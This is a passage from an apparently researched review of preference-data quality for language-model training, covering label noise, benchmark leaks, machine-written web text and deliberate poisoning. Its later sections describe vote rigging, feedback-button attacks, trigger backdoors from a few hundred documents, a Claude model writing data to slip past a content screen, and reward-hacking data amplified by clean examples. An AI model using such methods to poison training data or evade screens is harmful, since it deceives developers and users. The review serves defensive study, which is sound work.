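Without deliberately flipped labels, RE-PO raised Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.5% with plain DPO to 35.5%, and Llama's from 40.8% to 44.1%. The Mistral gain depends heavily on RE-PO's initial guess about reliability. The score was 35.5% with a guess of 0.9, but only 30.9% to 31.4% with the other three guesses tested. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO added 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. Datasets made from forum votes don't identify the voters, so a trainer would have to treat them as one annotator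 with a single error rate.

Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO adds a third possibility, that neither response is clearly better. It measures how strongly the policy favours the chosen response and compares this with the recent average. It then computes three weights from the result, for keeping the label, reversing it, or treating the pair as a tie, and uses them to mix the corresponding losses. The first few percent of training uses plain DPO, because an untrained policy's preferences are not useful for judging the labels. Without this delay and a rule that limits low-confidence corrections, the method did slightly worse than plain DPO.

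PLC-DPO relies on the policy learning the right order from most pairs before it memorises the wrong labels. Because it compares each pair with the average, it tends to treat weakly supported labels as possible errors even in a dataset without errors.

Cho and colleagues compared several losses on two public preference datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average win rate against a model trained with plain DPO on the same labels, so 50 means no difference. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering.

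| Training data | rDPO | Dr.DPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, no flips | 48.3 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar, 20% flips | 44.4 | 51.8 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar, 30% flips | 48.1 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, no flips | 50.0 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flips | 40.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flips | 41.5 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

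PLC-DPO and ROPO clearly helped when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped. But without flips, ROPO lost about three quarters of its comparisons on Nectar, so using it could badly hurt a model if the trainer had overestimated the noise. PLC-DPO didn't have this problem, though it gained almost nothing on these datasets without flips. RE-PO did much worse here than in Cao and colleagues' own tests. Cho and colleagues may have tested a different loss with a similar name in the rDPO column, since they cite a paper on length bias for that method.

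A Skywork reward model scored all of these comparisons, and it may overrate PLC-DPO. A model trained with PLC-DPO on unaltered UltraFeedback labels had a 76.9% win rate on Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, when the Skywork model picked the winners, but 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The Vicuna results also varied by about 7 points between training runs.

### Optimal transport

Pan and colleagues look for labels that don't fit in with those of similar responses. Optimal transport is a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here, one collection contains the labelled responses and the other contains the reward model's predictions. Matching response i's label to the prediction for response j costs

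cost = squared distance between texts i and j + loss between label i and prediction j

The distance comes from an existing language model's numerical representation of the texts. A correct label usually has a close match, because the model predicts something similar for that response or for one like it. If a response is labeled "bad" but the model predicts "good" for all similar responses, none of the matches is close.

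Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, so the model would still have to fit the labels that are hardest to match. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data and leaves the hardest-to-match part out of that training step. The best κ is about 1 minus the error rate, which the team estimates with Cleanlab. Relying on this estimate is a weak point for pair-based data such as SHP, where a Cleanlab estimate of 47.8% would make SelectiveRM leave out nearly half of the examples.

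With 20% of the training labels flipped, SelectiveRM explained more of the variation in the clean test labels than ordinary training did. The share rose from 8.7% to 30.8% on HelpSteer, from 39.5% to 46.1% on UltraFeedback and from 64.2% to 77.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of fifteen rival methods achieved most of this improvement, reaching 27.5%, 45.6% and 75.2%. With 5% flipped, SelectiveRM reached 37.6%, 47.4% and 79.1%. The team doesn't report results without flips, so it's unknown whether SelectiveRM does worse than ordinary training when the training labels are clean.

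The team also trained policies for 20 steps with the resulting reward models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a set of prompts designed to elicit toxic replies. A small improvement in the reward model can therefore improve the policy, at least in a short training run.

SelectiveRM assumes that similar texts should get similar scores and that wrong labels differ from the labels of similar texts. Pan and colleagues concede that this may fail if the noise resembles a consistent preference. For example, if a forum's users regularly upvote jokes in reply to medical questions, each joke's label matches those of similar jokes. The labels that differ come from the few voters who preferred the serious answer, and the method may leave those out instead.

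### Do random flips say much about web data?

Most of these tests reverse a fixed share of labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol, meant to represent human annotations that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. Random reversals represent misclicks well, but not forum errors that cluster on hard questions, late comments or popular misconceptions. Even Pan and colleagues, who criticise other methods for assuming uniform noise, appear to inject flips at a fixed rate for each label.

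A correction that assumes uniform flips can make every estimate worse when the errors are concentrated in some of the pairs. In the example with the bad tenth, a trainer might correctly estimate the overall error rate at 7% and apply the unbiased correction. On the bad tenth, this changes the observed 0.34 to 0.31, further from the true 0.9. On the other pairs, it changes a correct 0.9 to 0.97.

Methods that judge each label separately have a better chance, but only if the model can learn the right order from the rest of the data. RE-PO, PLC-DPO or SelectiveRM might find the mistakes if the bad tenth consists of scattered cooking questions and most similar questions have correct labels. If the bad tenth is a recognisable type, such as requests that a chatbot should refuse, the model can learn the reversed order for that type and give the few correct labels a low weight.

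Cho and colleagues reversed the labels of hard pairs in particular, rather than flipping labels uniformly. As the share of flips rose from 5% to 30%, PLC-DPO's average weight on reversing a label rose from 0.27 to 0.47. The weight moved in the right direction but was much larger than the share of reversed labels. Natural errors in the dataset may explain some of the excess. A more informative test for web data would reverse most labels within one recognisable category and then measure the policy's answers in that category.

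Random flips remain a useful minimum test. A loss that can't handle them is unlikely to handle anything harder, and the results without flips show how much a protective loss hurts performance when it isn't needed. But a loss that passes the test may still fail on clustered errors, and for some of those no loss function can help. If the better answer wins 34% of the time, the cause may be that 34% of people really prefer it, or that 90% do and errors reversed most of their labels. The two cases produce identical data, so telling them apart requires information from outside the dataset. This is why *CleanRM* combines its noisy labels with a small number of clean ones.

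## Leaked test questions and machine-written text in public data

Public data is contaminated in two ways. Test questions end up among the training prompts, and language models write some of the text on forums and Wikipedia, so votes and edits no longer always compare one person's work with another's.

### The Skywork dataset and RewardBench

In September 2024, Skywork AI released about 80,000 preference pairs selected from public datasets, along with two reward models trained on them. The larger model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team then told the developers that thousands of their training prompts seemed to overlap with the test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, counted 5,402 training prompts that shared a sequence of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. The matches involved 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts.

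Apparently nobody deliberately copied the leaked RewardBench prompts. Most came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B generated on its own. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation template, and the model fills in a question that a user might ask. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert of the RewardBench team suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model was reproducing them. One match is a set of instructions for a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, which two people are unlikely to have written independently. RewardBench also took some of its prompts from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so those prompts were already training data.

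Skywork's cleaned release leaves out the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, 4,957 in all according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). It isn't entirely clean, because the 445 matching prompts that remain still overlap with 460 RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues retrained both models on it and got these RewardBench scores:

| Category | 8B model, before → after | 27B model, before → after |
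|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 → 94.7 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
| Harder chat | 87.3 → 88.4 | 91.4 → 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 → 92.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 → 96.7 | 96.1 → 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 → 93.1 | 93.8 → 94.3 |

Both models' reasoning scores improved after some of the matching prompts were removed. If the leak had inflated the scores, these should have fallen most, because 530 of the 673 overlapping prompts were in mathematics and programming, according to Lambert's breakdown. Removing the remaining matches as well made almost no difference.

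The likely reason is that only the prompts had leaked, and the training pairs contained different answers from the ones RewardBench compares. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs taught preferences that differ from the benchmark's, which is plausible because another reward model, ArmoRM, had labelled them. The changes are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

By the same count, other popular datasets also contain prompts that match RewardBench, including 15,349 in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar. Lambert added a warning to the leaderboard for models known to have been trained on the Skywork data, but a leak in one dataset can affect many models. Liu and colleagues found in their later work on Skywork-Reward-V2 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

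### TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues deliberately included every TruthfulQA question in UltraFeedback to teach truthfulness, partly because the test's reference answers make it easier to judge a model's honesty. This leak is potentially worse than Skywork's because the preference labels may reflect those reference answers.

Zephyr and Notus were both trained on these questions and scored 57.45 and 54.37 on TruthfulQA. Argilla, which built Notus, hadn't known about the overlap and later warned that both scores were probably inaccurate. Lambert also reported the problem to the maintainers of a public leaderboard in the discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. The maintainers asked for a list of affected models and eventually closed the discussion for inactivity.

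The leaked questions may have had little effect on scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained a 13-billion-parameter model on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback, and its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7. Training on a version of UltraFeedback without those prompts raised the score to 69.3, and training on 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs raised it to 67.4. The 811 pairs may be too few to teach a model much, but most of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on having seen the questions.

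### Matching word sequences

The usual way to look for leaks is to search for long sequences of words that appear in both the test and the training data. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) searched for shared 13-word sequences between twelve benchmarks and four collections of web text. In nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions had a match in any collection. The highest rates were all in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages: 11.25% for BoolQ, 4.91% for SciQ and 1.39% for MMLU.

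These rates are probably too low, since the team searched at most a million documents per collection. But a match doesn't always reveal the answer. BoolQ, for example, supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question, so a model that has read the passage before still has to work out the answer.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether matches between test questions and training documents explained their main result, that models do better on a benchmark after training on documents with similar vocabulary. Removing the matching questions from the test changed the gain by at most 0.05 points. In one retraining run without the matching documents, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained.

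Chat logs are more likely than ordinary web pages to contain leaked test questions, presumably because people paste them into chatbots. *Tulu 3* (2024) warns that ShareGPT, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat are likely to overlap with existing benchmarks. Careful selection can keep the overlap low. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked the Tulu 3 preference mixture against 17 benchmarks and found 2.72% overlap with PopQA, 0.61% with TruthfulQA and none with GSM8K.

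Searching for matching seven-word sequences can turn up stock phrases that aren't evidence of a leak, while searching for thirteen-word sequences can miss short questions altogether. No length works if the wording has changed. Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, or writing "a." instead of "A)", may be enough to hide a leaked question.

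### Matching meaning

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a test of short Python problems. One question asks for a function "to flatten a given nested list structure". The training data for Olmo 3, an open language model, contains a function whose notes describe its input as a list that may contain other lists and its output as a flattened list of all elements. Anyone who has learned that function can solve the test question, but the question and the notes share no long sequence of words.

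To find such cases, the team searched with an embedding model for the training texts closest in meaning to each test question. Even among very similar pairs, 15% to 40% were not duplicates, so a Gemini model judged each candidate pair, and a stronger one checked the pairs that it flagged. The team then ran standard filters on the confirmed duplicates. The table shows the share that each filter would have removed for MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems.

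| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Any shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems. Some of these duplicates were in the preference pairs used for DPO. The MBPP result is convincing, since about 40% of the closest matches were real duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain because it counts a problem as duplicated if any of 100 candidates passes. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs would flag 63% of problems by chance. The first Gemini model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% in a test against human labels, so the figure's reliability depends heavily on how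 many of these errors the second model caught.

It is also debatable whether every duplicate is a leak. Flattening a nested list, for example, is a textbook exercise that a model well trained in programming would have seen.

A compromise is to search for word sequences but count similar words as matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test questions that only this kind of search flagged. Developers now combine several methods. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the team searched for shared sequences of 8 and 13 words and for similar meaning, then had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the pairs that scored high on either search.

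### Better models or only better scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on reworded test questions raises scores. They used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, because they had found no versions of it in Olmo 3's training data. They reworded each of 125 problems four ways and mixed these 500 texts with 9,500 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 problems than models trained only on ordinary examples.

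These models had learned something about MuSR problems in general. Olmo 3's gain didn't carry over to a similar test of detective stories, but the model scored close to chance on that test anyway. The contamination was also heavy, since one benchmark made up 5% of the training data.

Results differed for other benchmarks. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the model's score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had become better at writing short programs. Training on reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, a third benchmark, barely helped, and one version made the model worse.

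Zhilin Wang found the best evidence that a reward model's score can be misleading. In one part of JudgeBench, a test with difficult questions, the model answering the questions must repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is correct. Four Skywork reward models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. Skywork's best model, trained on 40 million pairs, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, below a version trained on fewer pairs.

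That drop amounts to about 21 of 154 questions. The best model had apparently learned to use the quirks of this test, though Wang concedes that the experiment doesn't prove contamination. Skywork hasn't released the data, so nobody outside the company can check. Wang argues that current leaderboards reward this secrecy, because others can find leaks only in data that developers publish.

Leaked questions can therefore distort measurement, but none of these experiments shows that they make a model worse. The Skywork and TruthfulQA cases, the best documented in preference data, don't even show inflated scores.

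### How much public text do machines write?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. Their sample covers 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share is 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains. These include Yahoo and WordPress.org as well as Wikimedia, so the figure isn't an estimate for Wikipedia.

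All such estimates depend on detectors, which make mistakes in both directions. If a detector catches a share s of machine-written texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose machines wrote 2% of a forum's comments, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of human comments. The detector will flag 2.58% of all comments, and 38% of the flagged ones will be human. Visokay and colleagues correct for such errors using error rates that vary by language, type of site and length of text. One of their detectors, Binoculars, caught only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so they used it only for English.

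*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.36% of a sample of 2,909 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 were machine-written. The researchers set two detectors to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles and Binoculars flagged 96, but only 45 were flagged by both. The estimate is GPTZero's 5.36% minus one point for false alarms, which assumes that GPTZero misses no machine-written articles. If it misses a fifth of them, the estimate rises to 5.5%. The 45 articles flagged by both detectors are only 1.5% of the sample, but nearly all of them are probably machine-written, since the detectors never both flagged the same older article.

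The flagged articles had fewer references than other new ones. When people use Wikipedia to check facts, an unsourced claim that one model made up could count as support for the same claim in another model's answer. An old copy of Wikipedia, such as the one FLAME uses, avoids this problem because it predates ChatGPT.

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 9 million longer Reddit comments from 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They describe machine-written text as marginal overall, with monthly peaks of 6.3% in r/askscience and 8.5% in r/teenagers. They flagged only comments that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written, so they probably missed many. But they also report that the rate in r/teenagers was high in every period, even before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that some of the comments flagged there were false positives.

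*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares 223,775 comments from 149 communities. Machine-written comments didn't increase faster in communities that exchange information than in others. The comparison can't rule out an equal rise everywhere, and one of its two detectors could reliably recognise only text from GPT-4o. Neither of these Reddit studies covers Stack Exchange, the forum whose votes trained the best reward models.

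### Do the votes still mean anything?

La Cava and colleagues compared the votes for machine-written and human comments in the same subreddit and month and found them similar, though a few machine-written comments did better. A preference pair made from these votes still records what people preferred, whoever wrote the comments. The votes would become less useful if readers consistently favoured or penalised chatbot style, because a reward model could learn to score answers by who wrote them instead of by their quality.

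Machine-written forum comments may slightly benefit a reward model, because they probably look more like a policy's answers than human comments do. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained on ready-made pairs were less accurate on answers written by the policy. None of the teams that measured machine-written text trained a reward model with and without it, so harm to the model is still only a plausible worry.

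A cautious trainer can limit the data to posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of Stack Exchange's archive is older than that, but those posts don't cover newer software.

### A smaller and less open supply

Fewer people now ask questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Reddit seems to have held up better, since requests for information there did not decline. The loss on Stack Overflow is more serious for preference data, and is probably greatest among the routine questions that a chatbot answers well.

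The data has also become harder to access. Stack Exchange posts carry a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with attribution, if adapted versions keep the same licence. But since 2024 the company has asked people who download its data not to train language models on it. Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023 and has since sold access to Google and OpenAI. The Stanford team's Reddit pairs are available only under Reddit's own terms. Wikimedia still gives away complete copies of Wikipedia and its edit history, and charges heavy commercial users for a faster feed.

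As a result, a large company can buy fresh Reddit votes, while a university group often has to work with old copies. Chatbot comparisons don't fully solve this, because their licences vary too. In the Chatbot Arena data that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* covers, the 2023 release limits the chatbots' answers to non-commercial use, while the 2024 release allows commercial use.

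## Deliberate manipulation of votes, pages and datasets

Poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of public data to affect a model, whereas test questions and chatbot text usually end up in that data without anyone intending to affect one. Who has the chance to poison the data depends on the source.

| Source | Who can change it | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Anyone with enough accounts | Models that recommend their product or opinion |
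| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | A false claim in the copies that developers download |
| Chatbot comparisons | Any visitor to the site | A higher place on a public leaderboard |
| Feedback buttons | Any user | A false belief in a chatbot that many people use |
| Shared datasets | Maintainers, contractors, anyone who uploads an altered copy | A hidden behaviour in models trained on the data |

Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes, so a few false votes can decide a preference pair. If an honest answer has 8 votes and an advertisement has 3, six false votes put the advertisement ahead. If the trainer requires a twofold lead, as the Stanford team recommends, the advertisement needs 13 false votes, which is still easy for a company with fifty accounts. The damage also depends on how the trainer builds pairs. A comment that beats 19 others in its thread could appear as the chosen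 response 19 times, whereas Askell and colleagues took only one pair from each Stack Exchange question.

Wikipedia's editors revert most obvious vandalism, but a copy of the site keeps any bad edit that was live when someone made the copy. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, the collection Tan and colleagues took their documents from. A reward that checks claims against a frozen copy, as FLAME's does, would keep treating any false edit in that copy as evidence after editors had removed it from the site.

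### Rigged votes and feedback

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, hides the names of the two chatbots until the user has voted. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this gives limited protection, because a simple classifier could recognise most of the 22 chatbots tested with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then added simulated rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Moving one of the top five models one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 conversations, because the site picks chatbots at random and the target rarely comes up.

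An attacker can waste fewer conversations by also voting in matchups that don't include the model they want to promote. Chatbot Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores for all models together, so a vote between two chatbots slightly changes the standing of others. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this method and improved some rankings with only hundreds of votes. In one example, a small model rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place when the votes were honest.

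Both teams measured rankings and trained no models. But developers also train on arena votes, and their data would include any rigged ones. Movva and colleagues repaired LMArena data by reversing only 1,000 labels, which made a reward model much safer. A similar number of malicious votes on the right kind of question could presumably make one much less safe. In early 2025, LMArena's operators knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard.

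Manipulating a model through feedback buttons may take even fewer people. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The user rewards unwanted answers that the model sometimes gives by chance. The attack planted invented facts, less secure programming habits and plausible but false financial news. Preference training here changed what the model stated as fact, although people often think of it as a way to adjust a model's manner. Success presumably depends on how much weight the developer gives to one person's votes.

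### How few examples are enough?

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoning as a share of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted several hidden behaviours by poisoning 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues later used, more than most attackers could place.

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish when the prompt contained a particular phrase. A behaviour that appears only in response to such a trigger is called a backdoor.

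The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may cancel out the effect of the extra clean text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

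*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* concludes that the share of poisoned examples matters, rather than the count. In its experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because 2,000 might already have been more than enough. The attacks in the two studies also plant different things, and there may be no single rule for all attacks.

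In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the preference data used to train a reward model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request. The table lists this result with others, including one by Wan and colleagues, also from 2023.

| Training stage | Model | Altered data | Outcome | Source |
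|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues |
| Pretraining | The same | 100 documents | No working backdoor | Souly and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | T5 | 100 examples | Negative associations with chosen words | Wan and colleagues, 2023 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | About 500 among 100,000 clean ones | German answers after a trigger | Clarke and colleagues |
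| Preference data | Chat model | Less than about 5% | No universal backdoor | Rando and Tramèr, 2023 |

For a forum dataset, it matters a great deal whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the pairs or a fixed number. Five per cent of WorldPM's 15 million pairs is 750,000, far more than any plausible campaign could control, but one person might produce 250 pairs in an afternoon. Souly and colleagues point out that the earlier attacks on preference data didn't vary the amount of clean data, so their results can't establish which figure is closer to what an attacker would need.

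An advertiser can promote a brand of headphones without planting a backdoor. The campaign only has to outnumber the honest votes on questions about headphones, and the millions of preference pairs about other subjects offer little protection. Honest errors concentrated in one category cause the same problem.

The 250-document result also has limits. Anthropic stresses that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour, and UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says only that attacks may be easier than people had believed. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

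Targeted repair works faster. *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press report on the study, says that training on 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 examples almost removed it. But writing those examples requires knowing the trigger, which a real attacker wouldn't disclose.

### What a content screen misses

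One defence is to have a model screen the data and remove anything harmful. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested such a screen at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write training data that would get past the screen and misalign a small research model, making it behave badly on subjects well beyond those in the data. Given enough attempts against the screen, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

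The game was designed to favour the attacker. An outsider usually can't test thousands of drafts against a company's private screen, and Anthropic uses this screen alongside other defences. Attackers can more easily test drafts against the filters for open datasets, since developers often publish the filter along with the data. The result also suggests why it is difficult to screen examples by reading them one at a time. A story about a villain is ordinary fiction, and a screen that rejected all such stories would remove a lot of good writing.

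Manipulation is even harder to screen for in preference pairs, because both responses can be harmless and only the label manipulated. If one response recommends brand A and the other brand B, nothing in either text shows that fifty fake accounts chose the winner.

Defenders may be unable to stop an attack even when they know what to look for. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises work on a hidden influence that survived an ideal filter and a complete rewording of the text. In *Phantom Transfer*, even very strong defences had little effect, although the attack failed for some combinations of subjects. It could make a model fonder of Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but could not make it fonder of Reagan when the prompt mentioned Catholicism.

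An attacker might also poison the data used to train a safety classifier. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied this attack on classifiers that Anthropic trains to detect forbidden requests and answers. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor was small and did not depend on the size of the training set. The backdoor tended to make the classifier less robust in general, so ordinary testing might reveal a problem.

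### Clean data can strengthen a hidden effect

Clarke and colleagues show how things can go wrong when a cautious developer trains a small model on a suspicious batch, sees no bad behaviour, and adds the batch to the main dataset.

In the simplest experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint traces of the model that wrote them. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the first model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, Qwen answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in response to the control prompts.

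This happens because the 5,000 lists always contain both the name and the number task, so the model can't learn from them which one goes with German. The task is much more prominent than the name, so the model associates German with the task, and the effect doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without German, so only the name can account for the German.

The team express this as a formula for the share L of the hidden trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present:

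L = 1 / [ 1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c) ]

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model, which is weak for the task (a) and strong for the name (c). With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however much is added.

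The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the effect. The model also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 for Qwen. But the formula can't explain why 50,000 poisoned examples taught a Gemma model the trait without any clean data.

A similar thing happened with misbehaviour. The team trained Qwen on examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grading rule without doing the task properly, paired with a system prompt that asked for reward hacking. Under that prompt, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of general questions before training, 6.7% after training on these examples alone, and 15.7% when four fifths of the examples were clean ones instead. Under an ordinary prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have found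 almost nothing. The team measured each training run at the point where its rate under the reward-hacking prompt was highest, which probably makes the 6.7% and 15.7% somewhat too high.

Clean data doesn't always help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with clean data nearly eliminated a hidden preference. Their own results come from small models and purpose-built data, and they didn't train on preference pairs. Still, the effect they found could occur with a forum dataset, because it contains many posts of the same kind and a few accounts or communities with recognisable habits. To rule it out, a developer has to test the finished mixture with prompts that resemble each source.

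### Limits on contributors and agreement among checkers

Limiting what one contributor can do doesn't require anyone to recognise a poisoned example. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* works out what such limits cost an attacker:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of recognising the chatbots

Without any defences, only the last term matters, and the researchers put it at $440. If the site allowed 100 conversations per account, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 2,060 accounts. Discounting votes on reused prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt to the attacker's cost. The same move would then cost at least $6,900, and about $450,000 if the attacker needed a new prompt for every conversation. Min and colleagues' method would lower these figures because it uses more of the conversations.

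The site can also look for unusual voting patterns. In the simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite wasn't involved, but missed those who copied the public ranking. Publishing slightly altered scores exposed the copiers, but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. The researchers accept that no defence stops someone who can hire enough real people.

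Capping each person's share of a training set may do little harm to model quality. WildReward's reward models, for example, improved when the same amount of data came from more users. Forum data is harder to protect this way, because public vote totals don't show who voted, and only the forum can link one person's accounts.

Another approach is to require several checkers to agree. *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* uses separate AI checkers for factual accuracy, safety, ethics and trustworthiness, and keeps a preference pair only if at least k of the n checkers approve it. Suppose each of four checkers wrongly approves 30% of poisoned pairs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

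| Rule | Poisoned pairs kept | Good pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | 90% |
| Three of four must approve | 8.4% | 94.8% |
| All four must approve | 0.8% | 65.6% |

Requiring approval from three of four checkers removes more poisoned data and keeps more good data than relying on a single checker. Requiring all four to approve removes nearly all the poisoned data but also a third of the good data. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reduced needless refusals and made training more robust to noisy labels, though stricter rules sometimes reduced factual coverage.

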